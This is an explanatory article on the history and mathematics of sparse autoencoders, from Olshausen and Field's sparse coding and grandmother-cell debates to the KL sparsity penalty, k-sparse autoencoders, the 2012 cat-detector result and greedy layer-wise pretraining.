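# Sparse autoencoders in early deep learning and the 2012 cat-detector neuron

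## Autoencoders, sparse codes and the idea of a unit for one thing

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its internal units close to zero. It needs no labeled data. Between about 2006 and 2012, many machine-learning researchers hoped that networks of this kind would learn useful features of images, sounds and text without labels, and that classifiers could then use those features. The best-known result is the "cat neuron". In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a very large relative of the sparse autoencoder on unlabeled still frames from ten million YouTube videos. They found individual units that responded selectively to human faces, to human bodies and to cat faces.

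The 2012 cat-detector result combines two older lines of work. The first is a method for describing an image with only a few elements at a time, and the second is a conjecture in neuroscience that some brain cells respond to one person or one kind of object and to little else.

### Units, layers and autoencoders

A neural network consists of units, each of which takes in several numbers and outputs one, its activation. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Ng, uses the sigmoid function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Units come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The input layer holds the data, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers in between are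 called "hidden" because the training data do not specify what values they should take.

Training changes the weights. With labeled data, each example comes with its right answer, for instance an image with the word "cat". The training algorithm compares the network's output with the label, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this, usually many thousands of times. Unlabeled images have no right answer to compare the output with, so an autoencoder uses the input itself as the right answer.

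Ng's example uses an image patch 10 pixels wide and 10 high. The brightness of each pixel is one input, which makes 100 inputs. These feed into 50 hidden units, each with 100 weights, which feed into 100 output units, each with 50 weights. The network has 10,000 weights and 150 biases in total, and it is trained to reproduce the input patch. To do this, it has to represent the patch with only 50 numbers. That would be very difficult if the pixels were independent random values, but in real patches neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and an edge that starts on one side usually continues towards the other. The network can use these regularities to compress the patch. After training, the useful result is the set of 50 hidden activations rather than the reconstruction. Another program can use these activations as a description of the patch in place of the raw pixels.

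A narrow hidden layer is one way to stop the network from copying its input. Ng notes that this version often learns something very close to principal components analysis, a statistical method that describes data by the directions along which they vary most. Another way is to allow many hidden units, perhaps more than there are pixels, and add a penalty that keeps each one near zero on most inputs. Ng's penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, pulls every unit's average activation towards a small value such as 0.05. An autoencoder with this kind of penalty is called a sparse autoencoder.

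### Why learn features at all

In this literature, a feature is a quantity that a program computes from the raw data to make the task easier, such as whether there is a vertical edge at a certain spot. Before 2012, people mostly designed the features for computer vision by hand, and the learning algorithm only fitted the last step, from features to answer. Ng writes that hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent years designing features for vision, audio and text. He admires much of this work but complains that designing features by hand scales badly to new problems.

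Labels cost labor as well. To build a face detector in the usual way, Le and colleagues point out, someone has to collect a large set of images and mark the ones that contain faces, often with a box around each face. Unlabeled images were cheap by comparison, and the internet held them by the million. Le and colleagues also had a scientific motive. If a network could form a face detector from unlabeled images, then it would be possible, at least in principle, that a baby learns to group faces together because it has seen many of them, with no reward or instruction. (Possible in principle is all that such an experiment could establish about babies.)

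Ng conceded that in vision the plain sparse autoencoder did not by itself match the best hand-designed features, though more elaborate versions often did. Le and colleagues wrote that most algorithms in this tradition had found only low-level features, such as edge and blob detectors. They suspected that researchers had missed higher-level features because they shrank their images and networks to keep training times manageable.

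### Sparse coding of natural images

Learning edge-like filters from raw images was itself difficult. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed how to learn a full set of them in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a study of the brain from a psychology department. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to structure of a certain orientation and scale within a small region of the visual field. Olshausen and Field asked whether these properties could be derived from the statistics of natural scenes. Other groups had trained unsupervised algorithms on natural images with the same hope, but according to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a complete set of filters with all of these properties.

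They treat an image patch I as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, each of which is itself a small picture. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of the i-th picture in the patch. The basis functions stay the same from one patch to the next, while the coefficients change. Training looks for the values of both that minimize

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

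The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, where σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the penalty's weight. For S they tried log(1 + x²), |x| and −e^(−x²), with similar results. Such a penalty favors few active coefficients. For example, suppose the squares of two coefficients add up to 1, and σ is 1. With the first choice of S, the penalty before weighting by λ is log 2, about 0.69, if one coefficient is zero, and 2 × log 1.5, about 0.81, if the two are equal in size. The reconstruction term keeps the coefficients from all collapsing to zero.

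For each patch, the procedure holds the basis functions fixed and finds the best coefficients; after every 100 patches, it shifts the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field first tested it on artificial images composed from known sparse ingredients, and it recovered the ingredients. Then they took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, cut them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and trained 192 basis functions on about 400,000 presentations. The vast majority became short oriented patterns, each with its own position and scale. Their match to real simple cells was decent but not close. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5. Principal components of natural image patches, by contrast, spread over the whole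 patch, and most of them resemble no known cell in the cortex. Principal components analysis also preserves as much of the image as it can, so the demand for sparseness seems to have made the difference.

Olshausen and Field showed that two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to produce filters like those of simple cells. It does not follow that the cortex optimizes for those goals, and they listed several other algorithms that might produce similar filters. Their work also left some things unexplained, including the direction selectivity of simple cells and the strongly nonlinear responses of cells at later stages of the visual pathway. Their model represents an image as a sum of small pictures, so it is linear and has only one layer. Le and colleagues, who acknowledge a strong debt to this work, identify this shallowness as its shortcoming.

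Sparse coding has no weights that compute the coefficients directly, so it requires a small optimization for every new patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its hidden activations in a single pass. Both methods permit what Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call an overcomplete code, one with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of elements can then describe the same patch, and the pressure for sparseness selects among them.

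### The "grandmother neuron"

Olshausen and Field took part of their reasoning from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. In a 1972 article, *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow argued that only a small proportion of cells at the upper levels of a sensory system is active at any time, and that the activity of each one carries a lot of meaning. He speculated that the purpose of processing in the higher centers is to represent the input fully with as few active cells as possible.

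Barlow argued against the idea of one cell per thing because a single cell could not represent the many aspects of a percept. He proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells instead. The name was a joke about William James, who in 1890 had imagined one "pontifical" cell as the seat of consciousness. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term "grandmother cell" to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon removes all of the roughly 18,000 cells that respond to a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every trace of his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same one-cell idea in 1967, under the name "gnostic units". In ensemble coding, the opposite extreme, one cell responds to wrinkles, another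 to white hair and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies the grandmother.

For a long time the best evidence for highly specific cells came from monkeys. Gross's laboratory had found cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, that fired selectively to faces and hands. But even the most selective face cells usually also fired, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and Gross thought they more likely worked as an ensemble. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that people used the term "grandmother cell" both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general. The 2012 cat unit would be the second kind. The most famous evidence from humans concerns particular people.

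That evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight patients with severe epilepsy. To find where the seizures began, surgeons had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is involved in memory. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made some cell fire. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, building, animal or object that had drawn a response. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells that they could not tell apart. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures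 shown.

Fifty-one of the 132 cells responded to one subject across different pictures of it. The researchers tested this by varying a firing threshold, counting hits and false alarms at each setting, and comparing the result with 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the letters of her name. Her written name looks nothing like her face, so the cell was responding to something more abstract than appearance.

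Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless declined to conclude that there is one cell for each person, and gave three reasons:

- Some of the cells responded to more than one individual or object. Among the 51 invariant signals, eight did.
- A session of about half an hour can cover only a tiny portion of the things a cell might respond to.
- They had found, within that half hour and with fewer than a hundred or so pictures, images that drove these cells. If each cell had only one subject in the world, that would have been a remarkable stroke of luck.

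In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues put numbers on the last argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. From the observed rate of responses, they estimated that a typical cell responds to between 0.2% and 1% of all the things a person can recognize. The region has on the order of a billion cells, so their central estimates imply that a typical picture activates between two and five million of them. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects, each cell responds to about 50 to 150. Waydo and colleagues regard these figures as upper bounds, because electrodes tend to miss cells that stay silent and because the patients saw mostly familiar subjects. The code is sparse, but far from having only one cell for each object.

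The "one thing" a cell responds to is also less clear than it first seems. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, mention cells that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow, or to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A researcher who had shown only Aniston or only Skywalker would have named the cell after that character or actor. The cells' location also complicates applying the idea to a vision network. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, associate these cells with memory for episodes and contrast them with the more distributed representations of the neocortex, which includes the visual areas.

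Le and colleagues took inspiration from the conjecture but stated it fairly cautiously. They wrote that the evidence suggests that some cells may be highly selective for a category such as faces, and perhaps even for specific people. They asked whether such selectivity could arise in an artificial network from unlabeled images alone.

### Dates

- **1996:** Olshausen and Field obtain edge-like filters from natural images by sparse coding.
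- **2006:** Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues show how to train a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data, before any training on labels.
- **2012:** Le and colleagues report units selective for faces, human bodies and cat faces.
- **2012–2015:** Computer vision turns to networks trained on labels from the start, and unsupervised pretraining falls out of use there.
- **2022–2023:** Researchers take up sparse autoencoders again, this time to interpret the activations of networks that others have already trained.

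## Training a sparse autoencoder with a KL sparsity target

Every student in CS294A, a Stanford course that prepared people for deep learning research, had to program a sparse autoencoder. Ng's lecture notes give the mathematics. UFLDL's *Exercise:Sparse Autoencoder*, a page of Stanford's online tutorial on unsupervised feature learning, adds the programming steps and a small practice network with 64 inputs, 25 hidden units and 64 outputs.

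### From image patches to a cost

In the exercise, the student's program cuts 10,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from random positions in ten photographs. For the filters in his notes, Ng whitened the images first, transforming them so that neighboring pixels became less correlated. On raw photographs, an autoencoder can reduce its error a lot just by learning that neighboring pixels are alike. Whitening removes this easy gain and leaves structure that involves many pixels at once, such as edges. The output units are sigmoids, so the pixel values also have to lie between 0 and 1. A common method is to clip the few extreme values and rescale the rest to between 0.1 and 0.9.

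The weights start as small random numbers. If they all started equal, all the hidden units would compute the same value, get the same correction and stay identical throughout training.

Each round of training begins with a forward pass: for every patch x, the program computes the activation aⱼ(x) of each hidden unit j, and from these activations the reconstruction x̂. Next it averages each hidden unit's activation over all m patches:

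$$\hat\rho_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_j\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

With these averages it can compute the cost of the current weights:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac12\big\|\hat x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\big\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum W^2+\beta\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weight decay, adds up the squares of all the weights in both layers (but not the biases) and so favors small weights. The third is the sparsity penalty. Here ρ is the target for the average activation, and the constants λ and β set how much the second and third terms count. For one hidden unit, the penalty is

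$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j)=\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j}+(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This formula treats a hidden unit as a switch that is on with probability ρ̂ⱼ, and compares it with a switch that is on with probability ρ. The result is zero when the two probabilities are equal, rises as they move apart, and goes to infinity as ρ̂ⱼ approaches 0 or 1.

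### The extra term in backpropagation

To lower the cost, the program needs the slope of the cost with respect to every weight. Backpropagation finds these slopes by working backwards from the output. For each unit and each patch, it computes an error term δ, the slope of the cost with respect to z, the unit's weighted sum. The slope for a weight is then the δ of the unit that the weight feeds into, multiplied by the activation that it carries. In an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, the error term of hidden unit i is

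$$\delta_i=\Big(\sum_j W_{ji}\,\delta_j^{\text{out}}\Big)f'(z_i)$$

The sum runs over the output units, and f′(z) = a(1 − a) is the slope of the sigmoid.

Ng gives the change that the sparsity penalty requires but leaves out its derivation, which needs only the chain rule. The slope of the penalty with respect to a unit's average activation is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\hat\rho_i}=-\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i}+\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}$$

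The average depends on the unit's weighted sum for one particular patch through that patch's share of the average, so its slope there is f′(zᵢ)/m. Multiplying the two gives the effect of that patch on the penalty. The squared error already contains the same factor 1/m, so the rest can go straight into the error term:

$$\delta_i=\Big(\sum_j W_{ji}\,\delta_j^{\text{out}}+\beta\Big(-\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i}+\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}\Big)\Big)f'(z_i)$$

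This changes one line of code. But the new term contains ρ̂ᵢ, which depends on every patch in the training set, so the program must run all the patches forward before it can backpropagate any of them. If the activations fit in memory, it can store and reuse them. Otherwise, it must run every patch forward once to compute the averages and again before backpropagating.

With large data sets, people usually train on small random batches, and a unit's average activation over a small batch is unreliable. Suppose a unit is fully on for 5% of patches and off for the rest, which meets a target of 0.05 exactly. The probability that it is off for every patch in a batch of 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Its average over such a batch is close to zero, so the penalty pushes it to become more active even though it already meets the target.

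### A worked example

Suppose the target ρ is 0.05 and three hidden units have average activations of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The penalty for the first unit, using natural logarithms, is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.80) ≈ −0.069 + 0.163 ≈ 0.094. The slope of the penalty with respect to that unit's average activation is −0.05/0.20 + 0.95/0.80, or about +0.94.

| Average activation | Penalty | Slope with respect to the average | Slope with respect to the weighted sum z |
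|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.094 | +0.94 | +0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | −4.04 | −0.04 |

Training moves against the slope, so the penalty makes the first unit less active, has no effect on the second, and makes the third more active.

The figure of −4.04 exaggerates the push on the third unit, because training adjusts weights, which affect the average only through the sigmoid, and the sigmoid is nearly flat when a unit is almost off. The last column accounts for this in the simple case of a unit with the same activation on every patch. It multiplies the slope by ρ̂(1 − ρ̂), which gives ρ̂ − ρ. By this measure, the busy unit gets the stronger push. As a unit's average falls towards zero, this product approaches −0.05 rather than zero, because the growing factor 1/ρ̂ offsets the flattening of the sigmoid.

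### Meeting the target without being selective

The penalty depends only on a unit's average activation, and very different units can have the same average. *Biasing Restricted Boltzmann Machines to Manipulate Latent Selectivity and Sparsity* (Goh, Thome and Cord, 2010) points out the extreme case of a unit that outputs exactly ρ for every input. Its activation carries no information about the input, yet its penalty is zero. With ρ = 0.05, a unit that is fully on for one patch in twenty and off for the rest has the same penalty.

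The squared reconstruction error normally keeps a unit from staying constant. A constant unit adds the same amount to every reconstruction, which the output biases can already do. The network can lower its error by making the unit vary with the input.

An average activation of 0.05 does not by itself make a unit selective, since the activation could vary only slightly around 0.05. But large variation is more useful to the output layer. Among all units with activations between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.05, the one that is always either fully on or fully off has the largest variance, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A unit that alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 has a variance of only 0.0001. To have the same effect on the reconstruction, it would need outgoing weights about 22 times as large, and the weight decay penalty on them would be 475 times as large. However, a unit that switches fully on and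 off needs larger incoming weights, which are also penalized. Selective units are therefore likely at sensible settings, but the training objective does not guarantee them.

Each unit can also be selective while the layer as a whole encodes the inputs poorly. Goh and colleagues distinguish the selectivity of one unit across many inputs from the sparsity of the whole layer's response to one input, and note that people often used the two words interchangeably. In one of their illustrations, a layer of ten units is shown ten inputs, and each unit is on for exactly two of them, so every unit meets a target of 0.2. But those two always come from the same three inputs, each of which turns on six or seven units, while the other seven inputs turn on none. The KL penalty is the same as it would be if the units were spread evenly across the inputs. Here again, only the reconstruction error discourages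 this arrangement, since all the inputs that turn on no units get the same code and therefore the same reconstruction.

They also objected that if a selective unit is on slightly too often, a penalty on its average activation pushes all its activations down, including the strong ones that make it selective. This applies less to Ng's version, in which the push on each patch contains the factor f′(z). That factor is close to zero when the unit is fully on or off, so most of the push falls on patches where the activation is intermediate.

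Goh and colleagues proposed setting a separate target for every unit on every input. Their method ranks a unit's activations from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest and raises each rank to the power 1/μ − 1, where μ is the desired average. With μ = 0.1, the power is 9, so the strongest activation gets a target of 1, one at rank 0.95 gets about 0.63, and the median gets about 0.002. They applied this across the units for each input and then across the inputs for each unit. When they applied only one of these steps, some units or some inputs remained consistently overactive or silent.

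### Settings and gradient checking

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing the number of hidden units, the sparsity target ρ, the sparsity penalty weight β and the weight decay λ. UFLDL's natural-image exercise has 25 hidden units, and its starter code, reproduced in the blog post *Deep Learning 练习一*, sets ρ = 0.01, β = 3 and λ = 0.0001. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, UFLDL's *Exercise Vectorization* recommends 196 hidden units, ρ = 0.1, β = 3 and λ = 0.003. In practice, people tried several values and looked at the filters.

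If hidden units were only ever on or off, ρ times the number of units would give the average number active per input. With 196 units and a target of 0.1, about 20 would be active for a typical digit. With 25 units and a target of 0.01, the average would be a quarter of a unit, so at least three patches in four would activate none. The network has to rely on small, graded activations to reconstruct those patches. Even for the standard exercise, then, it is only approximately true that a few units switch on while the rest stay off.

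If β is too small, the average activations drift away from the target, and if it is too large, the penalty dominates and reconstruction suffers. A histogram of the average activations should show them near ρ but not all tightly bunched around it, since some features are more common in images than others. Weight decay also needs a moderate value, because too much shrinks the filters towards zero and too little lets the output layer amplify tiny activations.

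Backpropagation code is easy to get wrong, and the errors are hard to notice. Ng warns that a program which trains only some of the layers, or leaves out the biases, can still produce results that look reasonable. He recommends checking each slope numerically. For a parameter θ, one raises and lowers it by a small amount ε, such as 0.0001, and computes

$$\frac{J(\theta+\varepsilon)-J(\theta-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}$$

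The numerical slope should agree with the slope from backpropagation to at least four significant digits. The check needs two evaluations of the full cost for every parameter, so a single check of the small exercise network, which has 3,289 parameters, takes 6,578 evaluations. UFLDL therefore suggests running it on a tiny version with one or two hidden units and ten patches, and turning it off for the real training. It also suggests checking the squared error alone first, with λ and β set to zero, then adding the other terms once that works. McCormick's *Deep Learning Tutorial* advises readers to disable the check for the digit network, which has over 300,000 parameters, because he found it so slow.

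Plain gradient descent, which takes small repeated steps, would work with correct slopes. The exercise instead uses L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that estimates how the slopes change and sets its step sizes automatically. UFLDL's implementation ran in about five minutes on a fast computer.

### Edge filters

What has a hidden unit learned to detect? For a unit in the first layer there is an exact answer to a narrower question, namely which input activates it most. The sigmoid always rises with the weighted sum, so the best input is the one with the largest weighted sum. Without some limit there is no such input, because one could always make the pixel values larger. Ng limits the sum of the squared pixel values to 1. The best value for pixel j is then

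$$x_j=\frac{W_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k W_{ik}^2}}$$

The unit's preferred input is its own weights, scaled to length 1. With only two pixels and weights of 3 and 4, the preferred input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 5. The input (1, 0), which lights only the first pixel, gives 3. No input of length 1 gives more than 5, because a weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights. Units in deeper layers have no formula this simple, so researchers have to search for their preferred images numerically.

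McCormick reasonably questions this interpretation because real images do not all have the same length. A high-contrast patch that matches the weights badly can produce a larger activation than a faint patch that matches them well. McCormick suspects that whitening reduces the problem by giving most patches similarly high contrast, but does not claim to be sure.

Ng trained 100 hidden units on whitened 10-by-10-pixel image patches and displayed the input that most strongly activates each unit. Nearly all of these inputs are edges at various positions and orientations, much like the basis functions that Olshausen and Field obtained by sparse coding in 1996. The exercise counts a run as successful if it produces filters like these, and it also shows examples from runs with bugs or badly chosen settings.

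There are several ways to recognize a failed run:

- **Noisy filters.** The picture has no coherent structure, only random light and dark pixels. Usually the slopes are wrong, training stopped too early, or the settings are poor.
- **Dead units.** The unit's activation is close to zero for every patch. Its filter can be misleading, because the formula scales all weights to length 1, so even a unit whose weights have barely grown shows up as a picture with full contrast. The average activations reveal the problem more reliably.
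- **Copied inputs.** With at least as many hidden units as pixels and a weak sparsity penalty, each hidden unit can simply pass on one pixel. The filters are then single dots. The reconstruction is almost perfect, so a low error by itself is no sign of success.

Most other methods of the period also produced edge filters, so these filters do not show that the KL penalty in particular is the right one.

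### Activity targets in restricted Boltzmann machines

The idea of a target for average activation came from work on a different kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. This network has one visible and one hidden layer and assigns a probability to every possible input. Each hidden unit switches on at random, with a probability that a sigmoid computes from the input. Training makes the data more probable and the network's own reconstructions less probable.

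Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, observed that these networks tend to learn codes in which many units are active, with diffuse filters. They added a penalty on the squared difference between each hidden unit's average activation and a low target p (0.02 in the first layer). With 400 hidden units and natural image patches of 14 by 14 pixels, they obtained oriented edge filters. They could sometimes get edges without the penalty, after long training and careful tuning, but the penalty made a clear difference when they trained a second layer on the first. In the sparse network, 17% of second-layer units responded most strongly to a pair of lines meeting at 60 to 120 degrees, compared with 2% in the ordinary network and 22% of cells in the corresponding area of the monkey brain, V2.

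Lee and colleagues also ran into the problem with small batches. They trained on 200 patches at a time and knew that this gave biased estimates of the penalty's gradient. They therefore let the penalty change only the biases, which directly control how active a unit is, and left the weights to the rest of the training. This is simple, but the two updates can work against each other. The penalty keeps lowering a unit's bias to limit its activity, while the rest of the training keeps increasing its weights to make it useful.

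Nair and Hinton (2009), in *3D Object Recognition with Deep Belief Nets*, replaced the squared difference with the cross-entropy between the desired and the actual probability of being on. As a cost to minimize, it is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

where q is the unit's average activation. This is the KL penalty plus a constant. The constant depends only on p, so both have the same slope, and training cannot distinguish them. For q, Nair and Hinton used a running average. After each batch of 100 examples, they kept 90% of the old value and added 10% of the batch's average, which smooths out the accidents of a single batch without a pass over all the data. They changed both biases and weights, and found that p = 0.1 worked well for photographs of toys. They chose the strength of the penalty so that q stayed close to p on average but still varied from unit to unit.

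Later papers disagree about who introduced this form. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) attributes a KL penalty to both Lee and colleagues and Nair and Hinton, but the objective in Lee and colleagues' 2007 paper contains the squared difference and no logarithms. Goh and colleagues (2010) credit the cross-entropy to Nair and Hinton alone, which is consistent with the equations. Nair and Hinton's paper appears to be the earliest in this line of work to use it. Ng's notes apply the same penalty to autoencoders and write it as a KL divergence.

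The choice between the squared and KL penalties matters most for silent units. With a target of 0.05 and a unit whose activation is 0.20 for every input, the slope of the squared penalty with respect to the weighted sum is about a third of the KL penalty's slope. If the activation is 0.001 for every input, the ratio is about 1 to 500, because the squared penalty has no factor 1/ρ̂ to offset the flat sigmoid. No single β could correct for both cases. Nair and Hinton list the revival of underactive units as an added advantage of their penalty. In practice the gap may have been smaller, since Goh and colleagues describe the updates in both papers as proportional to q − p.

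### Penalties and limits on each input's code

An activity target controls how often each unit is active but does not limit how many are active at once. Several other methods act directly on each input's code.

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) placed a "sparsifying" function between the encoder and the decoder, which produces a code with few active elements and nearly all values close to 0 or 1. For each image patch, training first searches for a code that reconstructs the patch well while staying close to the encoder's output, then adjusts the encoder and decoder to fit that code better. The search slows training, but the trained encoder can produce a good starting code in one pass. The method learned pen strokes from handwritten digits and edge-like filters from natural images. A successor, *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (2007), uses the same weights for encoding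 and decoding and adds a sparsity penalty to the cost. One advantage of the penalty is that it avoids a calculation over all possible inputs, which models that assign probabilities require and which takes a lot of computation even to approximate.

The L1 penalty, which Olshausen and Field had tried for sparse coding, is simpler. It is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, examined the connection between sparse coding and autoencoders with rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. These units suit the L1 penalty well because they can output exactly zero, which a sigmoid never does. They also have no upper limit, so their average activation cannot be read as a probability and the KL formula does not apply. Because the L1 penalty is a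 plain sum over inputs, small batches do not bias it.

Unlike the KL penalty, an L1 penalty has no target activation. It pushes a unit's activity down equally hard whether the unit averages 0.20 or 0.01. A unit that never fires incurs no penalty, so L1 does nothing to reactivate it. L1 also shrinks the strong activations that the reconstruction needs. The network can even reduce the penalty without becoming sparser. If it halves every activation and doubles the outgoing weights, the penalty halves but a linear decoder gives the same reconstruction. Preventing this requires weight decay or a fixed length for the outgoing weights.

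Makhzani and Frey removed the penalty in their k-sparse autoencoder, which has linear hidden units. For each input, the network keeps the k largest activations, sets the others to zero, and reconstructs the input from what remains. Backpropagation then updates only the weights of the units it kept. Exactly k units are active for every input, and there is no β to tune. *Cardinality Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, by Swersky, Tarlow and colleagues, similarly limits how many hidden units in a restricted Boltzmann machine can be on at once.

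Makhzani and Frey also gave an argument for why a single pass can find the right code. Suppose an input is a weighted sum of k elements from the learned set, all of length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap (the absolute inner product) between any two elements. They proved that the k largest activations belong to the correct elements if kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest coefficient to the largest. This condition is strict because, with k = 25 and equal coefficients, no two elements may overlap by more than 0.02, which seems unlikely for a set of pen strokes. The theorem makes the method plausible but probably does not cover the networks they trained.

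A fixed k brings back the problem of dead units. Early in training, a few units have the largest activations. Training updates only those units' weights, so their activations stay the largest and the other units never learn. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with a large k and lowering it gradually, for instance from 100 to 15 over the first half of training. The KL target, by contrast, keeps every unit in use but allows some inputs to activate too many units and others too few.

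The choice of k also changes what the units learn. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, k = 100 gave small local fragments, k = 40 gave longer strokes, and k = 10 gave patterns so large that they no longer divided a digit into parts. To compare the features, Makhzani and Frey trained 1,000 hidden units without labels, froze them and fitted a simple classifier to their activations. The classifier mislabeled 1.35% of test digits with k = 25 and 2.10% with k = 10. The error was 1.81% with features from an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine and 7.20% with raw pixels. They did not test an autoencoder with a KL target, so the comparison does not show which kind of sparsity is better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) later applied the method to interpreting language models.

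The advantage of k-sparse features also depended on keeping them frozen. When Makhzani and Frey used the learned weights only as a starting point and trained them further on labels, the error fell to 1.08%. Starting instead from an autoencoder that switches off a random half of its hidden units during training, with no sparsity penalty, gave an error of 1.05%. The same network without pretraining had an error of 1.60%.

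## Stacking trained layers to pretrain a classifier

A single trained layer yields edges or pen strokes. To get more complex features, researchers from 2006 on trained a second layer on the activations of the first and a third on those of the second, then used the whole stack as the starting point for a classifier. With autoencoders as the layers, greedy layer-wise pretraining goes like this:

1. Train an autoencoder on the unlabeled data. Keep its hidden layer and discard its output layer.
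2. Freeze the hidden layer's weights and run every example through it.
3. Train a second autoencoder to reconstruct the resulting activations. Keep and freeze its hidden layer too, and continue until the network has as many layers as it should.
4. Add an output layer with one unit for each class.
5. Fine-tune: unfreeze all the weights and train the whole network on labeled examples by backpropagation.

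The procedure is called "greedy" because each layer is trained to represent its own input, without regard to the layers above it. A sparsity penalty such as the KL target is optional. The best-known early experiments did not use one, so their results are evidence for pretraining in general rather than for sparse autoencoders in particular.

### Why random starting weights worked badly

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) reports that before 2006, deep networks generally did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Researchers rarely published these results because they were negative.

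Part of the trouble is that backpropagation multiplies an error term by the weights and the sigmoid's slope at every layer, and that slope is never more than 1/4. Researchers commonly drew each starting weight at random between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of connections coming into the unit. If all layers are equally wide, these weights shrink a typical error term to about 0.58 of its size at each layer, and the slope shrinks it further to about 0.14. With five hidden layers, the error terms in the first layer start out more than 2,000 times smaller than those in the fifth. Larger starting weights don't easily fix this, because they push the units' outputs towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

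Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, emphasized a different difficulty. The lower layers have to supply what the upper layers will need at the end of training, while the upper layers have to use well what the lower layers will supply by then. Fitting the upper layers to finished lower ones is easy, but fitting both at once may not be, because the slope of the error for each layer reflects only the current state of the others. Low training error can also hide the problem, since the top two layers, if large enough, can fit the training set on top of almost any lower layers.

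### First results on handwritten digits

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, introduced the greedy procedure using restricted Boltzmann machines. Their network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. They trained each layer for 30 passes through 44,000 images, which took a few hours per layer. The network then misclassified 2.49% of the test digits. After fine-tuning and further training on all 60,000 training images, which took about a week in total, the error fell to 1.25%. The best comparable results they knew of were 1.4% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, and 1.51% for a network trained by backpropagation alone.

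On 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 15 fewer digits than the support vector machine. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for another six weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, so the exact margin means little. It mattered more that a network with three hidden layers and 1.7 million weights had trained successfully.

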